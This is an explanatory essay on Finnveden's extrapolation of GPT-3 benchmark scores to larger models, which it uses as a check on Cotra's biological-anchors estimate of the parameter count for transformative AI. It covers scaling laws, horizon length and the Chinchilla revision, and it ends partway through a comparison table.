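# Finnveden's "Extrapolating GPT-N performance" as a check on Cotra's biological anchors

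## What was Cotra's estimate, and why check it against benchmarks?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how large an AI model would have to be to transform the world economy, taking the human brain as the starting point. A few months later, in December, Lukas Finnveden used test scores to estimate how large a language model would have to be to score close to the maximum on a standard set of tests. He published the results on the forum LessWrong as *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. The two methods gave similar model sizes, which Finnveden counted as "some evidence" that Cotra's central figure was roughly right.

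### The basic quantities

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens of text. A token is a word or part of a word, and a word averages about 1.4 tokens. At each token, the network predicts the next one, and the training procedure adjusts all the parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable.

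Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. A network like GPT-3 uses about two FLOP per parameter for each prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Total training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For GPT-3, that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3e23 FLOP (a 3 followed by 23 zeros). Forecasters usually count such numbers in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

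Loss measures how badly a model predicts. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 2.2, about what a model the size of GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2 reaches, means the correct token typically got a probability of around 11%. Loss falls quite smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall, and a forecaster can use one to estimate how much data a network far larger than any existing one would need.

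### From the brain to a parameter count

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much compute it would take to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies of it were running. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. The working definition was AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling in about two and a half years instead of twenty-five.

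In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about the draft, Cotra told Daniel Filan that earlier forecasters in the tradition of Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil had estimated the brain's computing power and looked for the year in which a machine of that power would become cheap. This put human-level AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out the larger expense, which is training. A computer that could run a brain-like program is useless without the program, and machine learning finds the program through training.

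The main part of the draft, the neural-network anchor, still begins with the brain's speed. Cotra relied on a study by a colleague, Joseph Carlsmith. The brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP, which gives a central estimate of about 1e15 FLOP per second. There are about a thousand times fewer nerve cells than synapses, so the processes inside each cell would have to take a thousand times as much computation as a synapse's firing to change the total much. People who think the brain does far more computation than this reject that step in the argument. Scott Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, gives Carlsmith's range as 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second.

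Next Cotra added a factor of ten to account for two differences between models and brains. A transformative model need not do everything a brain does, which might save one order of magnitude. But human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones, often by a couple of orders of magnitude. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes, capture less detail and take more energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves do, but are much more expensive to manufacture. The net effect is one order of magnitude in the brain's favour, so the model runs on about 1e16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model processes as much material as a person would in one second. For a language model, that is the time taken to process three or four words, according to a 2022 summary of the draft by Epoch AI, a research group.

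To estimate the number of parameters from FLOP per second, Cotra looked at existing networks, which typically use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. A transformative model working at human pace would have to run about 0.1 to 10 times a second, judging by how often synapses fire, how fast people read and speak, and how quickly they react. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second per parameter, so a model using 1e16 FLOP per second could have 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. Cotra expected engineers to favour fewer parameters, since smaller models need less data, and settled on about 30 FLOP per second per parameter.

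The resulting median is about 3e14 parameters, roughly 1,700 times the size of GPT-3 and a little below the number of synapses in the brain. Alexander and others round it up to 1e15. The 80% interval that Finnveden quoted from the draft is very wide, running from 3e11 parameters, not quite twice the size of GPT-3, to 1e18.

### From parameters to training compute

A larger network needs more training data. Cotra estimated the number of samples with a scaling law of the form K × P^α, where P is the parameter count, and used values of about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α in a worked example. With 3e14 parameters this comes to roughly 6.5e14 samples, or two per parameter. The full formula is then:

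training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length, which is the amount of data, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change to the model makes it better or worse at the task. At H = 1, the central values multiply to about 6.5e30 FLOP, roughly 20 million times the compute used to train GPT-3.

H determines what counts as one sample. GPT-3 gets feedback on its prediction after every token, which a person would read in about a quarter of a second. A program learning the strategy game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. For a task such as learning a new skill, it might take several days of data to tell a good approach from a bad one, and Finnveden put the horizon for that at about 100,000 times GPT-3's. Compute rises in proportion to H because the model has to run for the whole of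 each sample.

Cotra called horizon length "currently my biggest source of uncertainty" and considered everything from one second to several years plausible. The case for long horizons starts with how slowly networks learn. GPT-3 had trained on about 3,000 years' worth of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly any job that relies on language. Cotra thought a model that transformed the economy would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The standard training procedure showed no sign of becoming that efficient, so Cotra thought training would have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning. Natural selection produced such learners, but the selection took place over generations that lasted months or years, and comparing two artificial learners might take as long.

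On the other hand, people can reward behaviour whose benefits they expect to come later, as adults do when they get small children to brush their teeth. Long decisions can often be broken into short steps of reasoning. Skills practised on short problems may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota used a horizon of about two minutes and learned to defeat human players in games that typically last about twenty.

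The overall effective horizon depends heavily on how the training data is divided among skills. In a toy calculation, Cotra assumes that a fixed share of the data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to those with the next shortest, and so on, up to skills that play out over 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

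Cotra did not choose one value but split the range into three bands and gave each a probability.

| Horizon | Range (subjective time) | Middle of the range | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3e34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 FLOP | 15% |

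These medians come from combining whole probability distributions, and they are somewhat lower than the product of the central values. Epoch AI listed different figures of 1e32, 3e34 and 1e37 FLOP, with 15% on the short band and 20% on the long one. The table follows the draft itself, and Alexander gave the same weights as the draft.

Cotra gave three other anchors a combined 25% of the weight. The lifetime anchor (about 1e28 FLOP) is based on the computation a brain does while growing up. The genome anchor (3e33) sets the parameter count equal to the number of bytes in human DNA. The evolution anchor (1e41) adds up the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra also ruled out anything below 1e23 FLOP, the compute used to train DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, and gave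 less weight to values up to 1e27. If so little compute were enough, some company would probably have trained such a model already.

All these figures assume 2020 methods, with a few years for researchers to design the best training run they could using what was known then. To get from compute to dates, Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would reduce the compute required, that computing would get cheaper and that budgets would grow. The resulting median year for transformative AI was about 2050, as Cotra recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). By 2026, Alexander no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*). Finnveden's comparison, however, concerns the parameter count, not the date.

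### Why look for a route that avoids the brain?

Cotra considered forecasting AI from its own track record but decided against it because, as Cotra explained to Filan, it is hard to choose which measure of progress to plot. Some people estimate that AI has automated 0.1% of jobs and conclude that the rest will take a thousand years. Others note that machines can now see, hear and handle language, and expect the rest within a few years. Still others might rank AI systems against bees, fish and primates, or against babies and schoolchildren, and each ranking suggests a different forecast. Brain computation is at least something one can try to measure.

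Cotra told Filan that the brain's FLOP per second was the most important number to get right, ahead even of horizon length, because it enters every anchor directly or indirectly. In the neural-network anchor it affects training compute twice, because a model that uses more FLOP per second also has more parameters, and more parameters need more data. An error of one order of magnitude in the model's FLOP per second therefore becomes an error of about two in training compute. Because all six anchors depend on the brain estimate, a mistake in it would affect them all. The later steps are also uncertain, since the factor of ten for inefficiency and the ratio of 30 between FLOP per second and parameters are both judgement calls, and Cotra presented them as such. Announcing the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux" and asked for feedback.

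Benchmarks solve part of the problem with the vertical axis. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so people can agree on a model's score even if they disagree about what it means. OpenAI had tested eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3, on the same set of benchmarks, which provided enough data to draw a trend.

Such a trend is relevant to Cotra's estimate because, in her framework, horizon length changes how much data a model needs, and hence the compute, but not how many parameters it needs. If matching people at tasks that last a year takes about 3e14 parameters, matching them at tasks that last a single token should take about the same number. Language models could already do single-token tasks in 2020, so Finnveden could estimate the size at which their scores would approach the maximum and use it as a second guess at Cotra's parameter count.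 That guess doesn't depend on synapses, on cameras and eyes, or on the ratio of speed to parameters. But it provides no evidence about horizon length, so even a perfect match wouldn't help choose between 1e31 and 1e38 FLOP.

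## How did Finnveden project GPT-3's scores to larger models?

Finnveden forecast benchmark scores from compute by combining two relationships. The first, which he fitted himself, predicts a model's scores from its loss. The second, a scaling law OpenAI had published earlier in 2020, gives the parameters and tokens a model needs to reach a given loss.

### The scores

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported scores for eight OpenAI models, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Finnveden used the few-shot results, where the prompt typically contained 10 to 100 solved examples and the model had to answer a new question without further training.

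Finnveden grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories. Seven test fairly ordinary language skills: translation, factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, finishing a passage, working out what a pronoun refers to, and SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight tests. The other four are analogies from the SAT college entrance exam, arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI, a set of deliberately tricky questions about whether one statement follows from another.

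Raw accuracies on these tests are hard to compare, because guessing earns 50% on a two-way choice and almost nothing on a sum. Finnveden therefore rescaled them:

normalized score = (accuracy − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Where the paper gave a human score, Finnveden set the maximum about five points above it. On WinoGrande, a pronoun test with two options per question, GPT-3 scored 77.7% and people scored 94.0%. He therefore assumed a maximum of 99%, which makes GPT-3's normalized score (77.7 − 50) / (99 − 50), or about 0.57.

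Researchers score translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Finnveden found no good figure for the maximum BLEU score and guessed 55. GPT-3's best translation result, 40.6 from German to English, is 74% of that maximum, but would be 90% if the maximum were 45. Human scores are also an unreliable reference point. A commenter who works on natural language processing argued that on many of these tests, human scores mostly reflect disagreement among the people labelling the answers, so a model can match them without understanding language as people do.

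Finally, Finnveden averaged the 11 categories with equal weight. Arithmetic has ten benchmarks, compared with a mean of about 4.5 per category, and GPT-3's arithmetic scores jump well above those of the smaller models. In a plain average over benchmarks, that jump alone makes overall progress seem to accelerate. Equal weighting removes most of this effect, but it also gives the single SAT test as much influence as all eight parts of SuperGLUE.

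### Why he plotted scores against loss

OpenAI trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, which makes a graph of scores against model size misleading. By the scaling law Finnveden used, the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, needed only about 1.5 billion tokens for efficient training but got 200 times that amount. GPT-3 needed about 310 billion, almost exactly what it received. The small models are therefore unusually good for their size, so a line drawn through all eight would be too flat and would understate the gain from making models larger when each gets a suitable amount of data.

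Finnveden plotted scores against loss because loss reflects both model size and the amount of training data. He used a logarithmic scale for loss because, under a power law, the logarithm of loss is linear in the logarithms of parameters, tokens and compute. The same axis can therefore also show any of these quantities.

This step relies on the method's central assumption, that loss can stand in for task performance. Finnveden assumed that a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on little text would score about the same on the benchmarks if they reached the same loss, apart from small deviations that average out. The method would fail if one kind of model were systematically better at the tasks. He was "quite happy" to assume that neither was, since lower loss had been an excellent predictor of better scores.

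The eight models can't test this very well. Because all of them saw the same text, loss fell in step with size, and there is no pair with equal loss and different mixtures of size and data. The smallest model trained on 2,400 tokens per parameter and GPT-3 on 1.7. At 3e14 parameters, Cotra's median, Finnveden's scaling law calls for only about 0.25, so the projection extends to a kind of model that OpenAI had not tried. (DeepMind's 2022 revision of the scaling laws moved the recommended ratio the other way, to about 20.)

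### What a given loss costs

The law itself comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

The fitted constants are αN = 0.076, αD = 0.103, Nc = 6.4e13 and Dc = 1.8e13. The first term in the brackets is the penalty for too few parameters, and the second is the penalty for too little data.

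Training takes about 6ND FLOP if the model sees each token once, so for a fixed budget more parameters mean fewer tokens. Raising N by 1% and cutting D by 1% leaves the compute unchanged. It shrinks the first term by about 0.74% (αN/αD is 0.74) and increases the second by 1%. The best mix is the one at which these two changes cancel out, which happens when the second term is 0.74 times the first. Solving for D gives:

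D = (αD/αN) × Dc × (N/Nc)^(αN/αD) ≈ 2.4e13 × (N/6.4e13)^0.74

Data (D) should therefore grow as N^0.74. Compute is proportional to N × D, so it should grow as N^1.74. A model ten times larger needs about 5.5 times the data and 55 times the compute.

A model with 1e12 parameters would be about six times the size of GPT-3. For this model, N/Nc is 1/64, and 64^0.74 is about 21.5, so D is 2.4e13 / 21.5, or 1.1e12 tokens. Training it would take 6 × 1e12 × 1.1e12 ≈ 6.8e24 FLOP, about 22 times the compute used for GPT-3.

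Substituting the best D back into the law gives the size and data needed for any target loss:

N ≈ 1.35e14 / L^13.2 and D ≈ 4.24e13 / L^9.71

Because the exponents are this large, cutting the loss by a tenth takes about four times the parameters, nearly three times the data and eleven times the compute.

The formula sets no lower limit on loss, but even a perfect model would have some loss left because nobody can predict every next word of real text. Kaplan and colleagues guessed very tentatively that the limit might be around 1.7, but the formula gives 1.45 for the model with 1e12 parameters and 0.94 for one with 3e14. Finnveden knew that the loss curve would have to bend, but he expected benchmark scores to keep rising with compute roughly as before even when it did. His forecast far from the data therefore depends more on a steady trend between compute and scores than on the loss formula.

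### Two laws that contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues had also published a second law, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute when data is unlimited. Under this law, the data for the best training run grows very slowly, roughly as compute to the power 0.27, compared with 0.42 for the mix derived above, even though the law looks like the more natural choice for a forecast about compute.

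The two laws conflict when extrapolated far enough. A model must see each of its D tokens at least once to learn from all of them, so the first law implies a minimum training compute of 6ND. The second law predicts more compute than this minimum at small scales, but less at large ones. Kaplan and colleagues noted the conflict and estimated that the two predictions cross at about 1e12 parameters and 1e12 tokens, uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. They expected their laws to break down at or before that point. They also conjectured that the crossing might mark where models of this kind have extracted all the reliable information in text and so reached their best possible performance.

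Finnveden preferred a less drastic explanation, which he took from later OpenAI work. Larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer passes through the data. Only the second law captures that improvement, because the first describes models trained until they stop improving. But training takes at least one pass, so the improvement ends once models learn all they can from a single pass. From then on, the first law with 6ND FLOP should be more accurate. He therefore used the first law throughout and trusted it more above 1e12 parameters than below.

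Finnveden allowed for some error. OpenAI used about six times as much compute to train GPT-3 as the formula gives for its loss, and he thought the formula would probably underestimate the compute for larger models by no more than that factor. Using another set of constants from the same paper would multiply his compute estimates by two to five. He also acknowledged that something unpredictable might happen where the laws cross.

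### Straight lines and S-curves

On the graph of normalized scores against the logarithm of loss, the trends for most categories look fairly straight and rise at similar rates. Finnveden extended these trends in two ways.

A straight line assumes that the trend continues unchanged. It can't do so indefinitely because scores can't exceed the maximum, and Finnveden thought the lines would reach milestones above 90% too early. He would not have been shocked if they were decent predictions up to about that level.

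The alternative is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near 0, climbs fastest at 0.5 and levels off towards 1. Finnveden expected most tasks to follow a curve like this, with a model first guessing, then quickly learning useful rules of thumb, and finally improving slowly as it nears the maximum score. Near the top of a sigmoid, the remaining error shrinks exponentially along the horizontal axis. Because that axis is logarithmic, error there follows a power law in compute, as researchers had found for loss.

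Noisy data rarely show where an S-curve will bend unless many of the points lie beyond the bend, and few of these did, so Finnveden fixed the midpoint at a score of 0.5. He treated the S-curves as his median forecast. He thought they were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, because the data still looked straight while the curves were about to flatten, but he called this speculation. An S-curve did suit the overall trend in a larger set of models, according to Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023).

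### Arithmetic, scrambled words and ANLI

Three categories don't fit the pattern. Their scores barely change across the smaller models, then rise sharply with GPT-3 in two of the categories and just begin to rise in the third, ANLI. Finnveden drew no straight lines for these three, and no sigmoid for ANLI.

The sharpest change is in arithmetic. The model with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit addition and subtraction about half the time and scored below 10% on every other operation. GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and around 25% on four-digit sums. It had not simply memorized the answers, since Brown and colleagues found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions they searched for in the training data. In the scrambling tests, GPT-3 removed stray characters from two thirds of the words, but none of the models could read a word spelled backwards.

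ANLI's makers designed it to be hard. They built it in three rounds, each time training a model on the earlier questions and then paying people to write new ones that fooled it. Models smaller than GPT-3 scored at chance. GPT-3 did modestly better, but even that gain may overstate its ability, as the commenter on natural language processing pointed out, because people wrote those questions to fool other models.

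How far to trust a smooth forecast depends partly on what explains the jumps. Finnveden thought that arithmetic and scrambling are narrow tasks, easy "once you understand the trick", so a model that starts to solve such problems soon gets most of them right. More scaling could bring surprises if the tasks that matter most for the economy are equally narrow, but the smooth average is the better guide if most of the value comes from doing many different things well. He became less worried about being very surprised by scaling alone.

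Another commenter attributed the sudden improvement in arithmetic to the way the models receive text. GPT-3 receives tokens rather than individual letters or digits, and the tokenizer splits numbers in odd places. According to *bpe blues +*, a post about the tokenizer, 2.0% of four-digit numbers are a single token, 95.7% are two tokens and 2.4% are three. A model has to learn which digits the tokens contain before it can line up the columns of a sum. On this account, the arithmetic itself is easy, and the sudden improvement comes when a model is large enough to have learned what the tokens contain. The commenter predicted that models given separate digits or letters would improve smoothly and match GPT-3 at much smaller sizes.

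Brown and colleagues had made a related remark about scrambling, which requires a model to split its tokens into letters. Later evidence supports part of the argument. Singh (2024) added commas to long numbers, which made the tokenizer group digits from the right, as people do when writing large numbers. Accuracy on addition rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Tokenization clearly makes arithmetic harder, but testing whether it caused the jump between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters would take a series of models of different sizes, trained with each digit as a separate token. If tokenization did cause the jump, then the jump is weak evidence about tasks that don't depend on spelling or digits, and there is less reason to expect similar surprises on them.

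### The projections

Finnveden concluded that near-optimal benchmark performance would take at least about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. He would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times as much had been enough, but thought 10,000 times might be. With 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much, he considered near-optimal performance more likely than not. The table lists the cost, parameters and tokens for each step. The costs are Finnveden's, at 2020 prices of 2.4e17 FLOP per dollar, and the parameters and tokens follow from the formulas above.

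| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Training FLOP | Cost | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 3e26 | about $1 billion | 9e12 | 6e12 |
| 100,000 times | 3e28 | about $100 billion | 1.3e14 | 4e13 |
| 1,000,000 times | 3e29 | about $1 trillion | 4.7e14 | 1.1e14 |

Cotra's median of 3e14 parameters falls between the last two rows, and this is the agreement that Finnveden noticed.

The costs in those rows were far beyond any company's research budget. Google was spending about $30 billion a year on all its research and development. But the prices assume that nothing improves, and Finnveden would not have been surprised by designs or training methods that needed 10 to 100 times less compute within five years. Weighing such gains against possible shortages of data, he lowered the cost by perhaps a factor of ten, to between $10 billion and $100 billion. Cheaper hardware over the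 next five to ten years would cut it to between $1 billion and $10 billion. The price of computing had fallen tenfold every three to four years over the previous four or five decades, but there had been only one such fall in the previous twelve years, and Cotra expected the next to take eight or nine.

Data was the other constraint. Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, held a little over 1e12 tokens, about enough for the model with 1e12 parameters. Finnveden listed further sources:

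- other languages, which might double the total
- the rest of the web, with perhaps 10 to 100 times more text of lower average quality
- some 40 million scanned books, or about 4e12 words
- video, if models could learn from the images as well as the speech
- private emails and documents, for companies willing to use them

He thought developers could get at least ten times as much text as Common Crawl held, and that having to use poorer data beyond that point might make training up to ten times more expensive. By his formula, the last two rows of the table require roughly 40 to 100 times as much text as Common Crawl held, so his median forecast was in the range where he expected data to become a problem.

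Running such a model would cost money too. In 2020 OpenAI charged one cent for 250 tokens from GPT-3. If the price rose in proportion to size, a model with about 3e13 parameters would cost one cent per word, comparable to paying someone $10 an hour to write 15 words a minute. Finnveden thought this could make a model that was still worse than people at everything too expensive for many small, menial jobs. But he expected better hardware and algorithms to make running the models at least ten times cheaper.

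*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* suggests that a model with near-optimal scores could do customer service, telemarketing, and much of the routine work of personal and research assistants, such as scheduling, finding citations and writing simple code. Finnveden thought engineers could adapt the model to such tasks quite easily, although putting it to use might take years. He did not expect it to automate most human economic activity or otherwise transform society. The commenter on natural language processing objected that journalism, management and engineering involve much more than the benchmarks measure. Finnveden agreed, and added that GPT-3 with six more orders of magnitude of compute would still not do those jobs as competently as a person.

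## Does the agreement show that Cotra's estimate was right?

Finnveden's comparison of test scores with a brain-based estimate depends on two premises:

1. A network needs about as many parameters to match people at long-horizon tasks as at short-horizon ones. Only the amount of training differs.
2. A model with near-optimal benchmark performance is roughly at human level on tasks with a horizon of one token.

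If both hold, the size at which models master the benchmarks is an estimate of the parameter count in Cotra's neural-network anchor. Finnveden projected that size to be roughly 1e14 to 5e14 parameters, and Cotra's median was 3e14. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden cautiously concluded that, within Cotra's framework, the projections "do not contradict the model's estimates" and are "some evidence for the median being roughly right".

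The summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, was a little more favorable. It called the match "quite noteworthy" because one number came from benchmark scores and the other from an estimate of the brain's computation. Its writer became more confident that both numbers were in the right range for human-like abilities.

### Do longer tasks need larger networks?

Finnveden took premise 1 from Cotra without testing it, and he was unsure whether horizon length was even "a coherent and important variable". In February 2023, *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a forum post, provided some evidence by introducing a set of experiments at OpenAI. Hilton, Tang and Schulman studied programs that learn from rewards, mostly in video games, in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023).

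Game scores don't improve as smoothly as loss does. In the shooting game StarPilot, a program needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues therefore rated each program by the least compute that any model of the same type needed to reach its score. On that scale, performance followed a law much like Kaplan's, with game interactions in place of tokens. The best model size grew as compute raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.8, a range that includes the values other researchers had measured for text.

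To isolate horizon length, they used a toy task in which a program labels handwritten digits and gets a reward for each correct answer. Each reward depends only on the latest answer, but they made the program spread the credit over earlier answers too, across a horizon h of between 1 and 256 steps. Crediting irrelevant answers adds noise, and the program needs more samples to average it out. In theory the number of samples should follow a straight line:

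samples ≈ a + b × h

The term a is the number of samples the task needs with immediate feedback, and b × h is the number of additional samples needed to work out which answer earned the reward. The number of samples needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this line closely, but less closely for short horizons and large models.

Cotra assumed that compute rises in proportion to the effective horizon. In the toy task, this is true only when b × h is much larger than a, so training for moderate horizons might take less compute than the anchor implies. But a commenter on the forum post pointed out that the experiment leaves out sparse rewards, which could increase the compute needed.

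The result is compatible with premise 1. If a longer horizon multiplies the samples needed by about the same factor for every model size, the size that reaches a given score with the least compute stays the same. But the result is a weak test of the premise, because a digit is no harder to recognize at h = 256 than at h = 1. Only the feedback gets harder to use, so there was little reason to expect the task to need a larger network. Running a company for a year, however, may take abilities that no one-token task requires. Hilton and colleagues acknowledged that their setup removes any need for exploration, and that few realistic tasks have steps as independent as these.

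They also found that a model of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on the video game Dota 2 as on the digits to use compute efficiently. That supports Cotra's assumption that data needs vary enormously between tasks, but it doesn't show that human-level play takes the same number of parameters as reading digits. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, still cites their finding that horizon length changes the multiplier in the scaling law but not the exponent.

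*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that horizon length is of no practical use for estimating the compute that transformative AI needs. Horizon length is hard to measure, and developers can avoid much of the compute that long tasks would require by training mostly on short tasks and only a little on long ones. People do something similar, since someone learning to run a company probably gets much of their feedback well before the annual results. These objections are mainly about compute. The second may even support premise 1, because a network that learns long tasks mostly through short ones may not need to be much larger.

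### Does mastering the benchmarks mean matching people?

Finnveden thought premise 2 could be wrong in either direction. The benchmarks might be too easy a standard, because they cover a small fraction of short-horizon tasks and he expected test makers to select harder questions as models improved. They also cover only language, while people can recognize images and sounds. If language takes up a fraction f of the brain, a model that could do every short task might have to be 1/f times as large as one that handled only language. Finnveden doubted that this correction was fair, since a text-only model would still be very useful. He thought the better comparison was with the share of the brain that plans or produces scientific ideas, and he had no idea whether that share was larger or smaller than f.

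On the other hand, the benchmarks might become too hard a standard. If test makers keep selecting questions that models get wrong, they may end up with narrow puzzles that rarely come up in practice. A model could then transform the economy while failing some of them. Showing a GPT-like model a few examples is also just one way to reach human level on short tasks, and researchers might find a much better one within a few years. Overall, Finnveden thought near-optimal scores were a somewhat easier target than human level on one-token tasks. But because he had considered only one method, he thought his parameter estimate was slightly more likely to be too high than too low.

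The commenter who works on natural language processing had deeper objections. Where human scores mostly reflect disagreement among the people labelling the answers, the commenter saw them as only a noise ceiling, above which the dataset can't be used to distinguish better models from worse ones. Reaching a human-level score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a model is reliable. The commenter also did not consider T5 transformative, although this Google model, given extra training on each task, had roughly matched people on SuperGLUE by 2020.

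Another objection was about few-shot testing. GPT-3 treats a prompt as text to continue, and the commenter saw no reason to expect its output to reflect what the user meant. In unusual cases, the output might depend on small details of the wording. People fill gaps in the instructions they are given with what they know about the purpose of the work, the rules and who is accountable for mistakes. A model that does well on short test questions may therefore be unreliable at work.

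The commenter also argued that a test's flaws become clear when models master it. The Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with their grammatical structure marked, was supposed to lead to programs that understood syntax and could use it to understand language. Models eventually made fewer errors on it than the human labels were estimated to contain, but they had learned only to diagram sentences, and no one quite knew what to do with the diagrams.

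Finnveden replied that no one needs a model that beats people on every question. Computers defeated the best chess players in the 1990s, but he thought people were still better in some positions, so a forecaster who required computers to be better in all of them would have been off by at least 20 years. He cared about when models could do most economically relevant one-token subtasks more cheaply than people. He was also less worried about flawed tests when a single model does well on nearly all of them after at most 100 examples of each. A few-shot model like this has to rely on patterns that work across many tasks, while a model with extra training on one dataset can exploit that dataset's quirks.

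They also disagreed about reliability. Finnveden guessed that 90% on these benchmarks would correspond to at least 99% in ordinary interactions, because test makers had chosen difficult and ambiguous questions. He thought an error rate of 0.1% to 1% was acceptable for the customer service and assistant work he had in mind. The commenter answered that researchers choose benchmarks largely because they are convenient and leave room for progress, and that models with high scores on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, could seem completely broken after five minutes of use.

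Finnveden conceded that beating people on every possible question would be much harder than mastering the benchmarks. He also agreed that someone would have to work out exactly what a job requires, and he did not expect anyone to automate a job by giving a very powerful language model a description and ten examples. But he thought the date at which a model mastered dozens of benchmarks would be some evidence about the pace of progress.

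Premise 2 is only about one-token tasks, so the fact that jobs involve much more doesn't refute it. The noise ceiling is a bigger problem. If scores level off because the labels are unreliable, the model size at which they level off is a lower limit on the size needed to match people, and the same tests can't show how much larger the true figure is. Finnveden partly allows for this by setting the maximum about five points above the human score, but those five points were a guess.

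### How much can such a match prove?

Cotra's 80% interval runs from 3e11 to 1e18 parameters, about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Almost any plausible result from the benchmarks would have fallen inside it, so a result inside it is weak evidence that the estimate was right. A result near the median is somewhat more informative, because a number picked at random from the interval, with every order of magnitude equally likely, would be within a factor of three of the median about one time in seven.

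The match was probably even less surprising than that. Both forecasters started from the fact that GPT-3 was not good enough, which ruled out most smaller sizes. Finnveden's milestone was also flexible, since his estimates for near-optimal scores ranged from 9e12 to 4.7e14 parameters. He also already knew Cotra's figure, because he had built his own replica of her model.

The two parameter counts come from largely separate evidence. The compute estimates are less independent, because both rely on a scaling law for data, and Finnveden noted that his extrapolation corresponds to one version of a law in Cotra's draft. The parameter comparison is therefore the better test, but only Finnveden's count depends on the scaling laws being right.

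### How the Chinchilla scaling laws separated the estimates

Under DeepMind's 2022 revision of the scaling laws, known as Chinchilla, the best amount of data grows in proportion to model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Hilton and colleagues noted that such measurements may be wrong if researchers take snapshots of one long training run instead of doing a separate run for each compute budget, with a learning rate schedule set for that budget.

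The revision moved the two forecasts in opposite directions, as Finnveden explained in the comments on *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, his April 2022 update, which added a new Google model. Cotra had fixed the number of parameters and calculated how much data they needed, so a greater need for data increased the compute required for training. Finnveden had fixed the score and looked for the least compute needed to reach it, which was lower under the new laws.

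He estimated the first effect by changing two inputs in his replica of Cotra's model. He raised the median data requirement for a model with 1e12 parameters from about 1.6e11 data points to DeepMind's figure of 2.12e13, which is about 130 times as many, or 2.1 orders of magnitude more. He also raised the exponent α, which sets how fast data grows with model size, from 0.8 to 1. Cotra's median network has 300 times as many parameters as the 1e12 model, so with the new exponent it needs 300 times as much data, instead of 300^0.8, or about 96 times. This adds another half an order of magnitude, for a total of 2.6.

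Because the replica combines whole probability distributions, its result was slightly different. Median training compute rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, the 5th percentile by about 2 and the 95th by about 3.5. The increase would be smaller starting from Cotra's worked example, which already used two samples per parameter. Raising that to 21 would increase compute only about tenfold.

Finnveden recalculated the benchmark side in May 2023. For each model in the GPT-3 series, he used the Kaplan scaling laws to find the numbers of parameters and tokens that would reach the model's loss with the least compute, and then entered those numbers into DeepMind's formula. This assumes that OpenAI and DeepMind were about equally good at training models when both used the mix of model size and data that Kaplan recommended. Entering GPT-3's actual model size and amount of data instead would change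 its equivalent compute by a factor of about 1.6.

On the new graph, the average benchmark score reached 90% at about 5e26 FLOP, compared with 1e28 before. The parameter and token counts below come from a separate calculation, not from Finnveden, using the Kaplan formula and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

| | Kaplan scaling laws | Chinchilla scaling laws |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for a 90% average | 1e28 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP |
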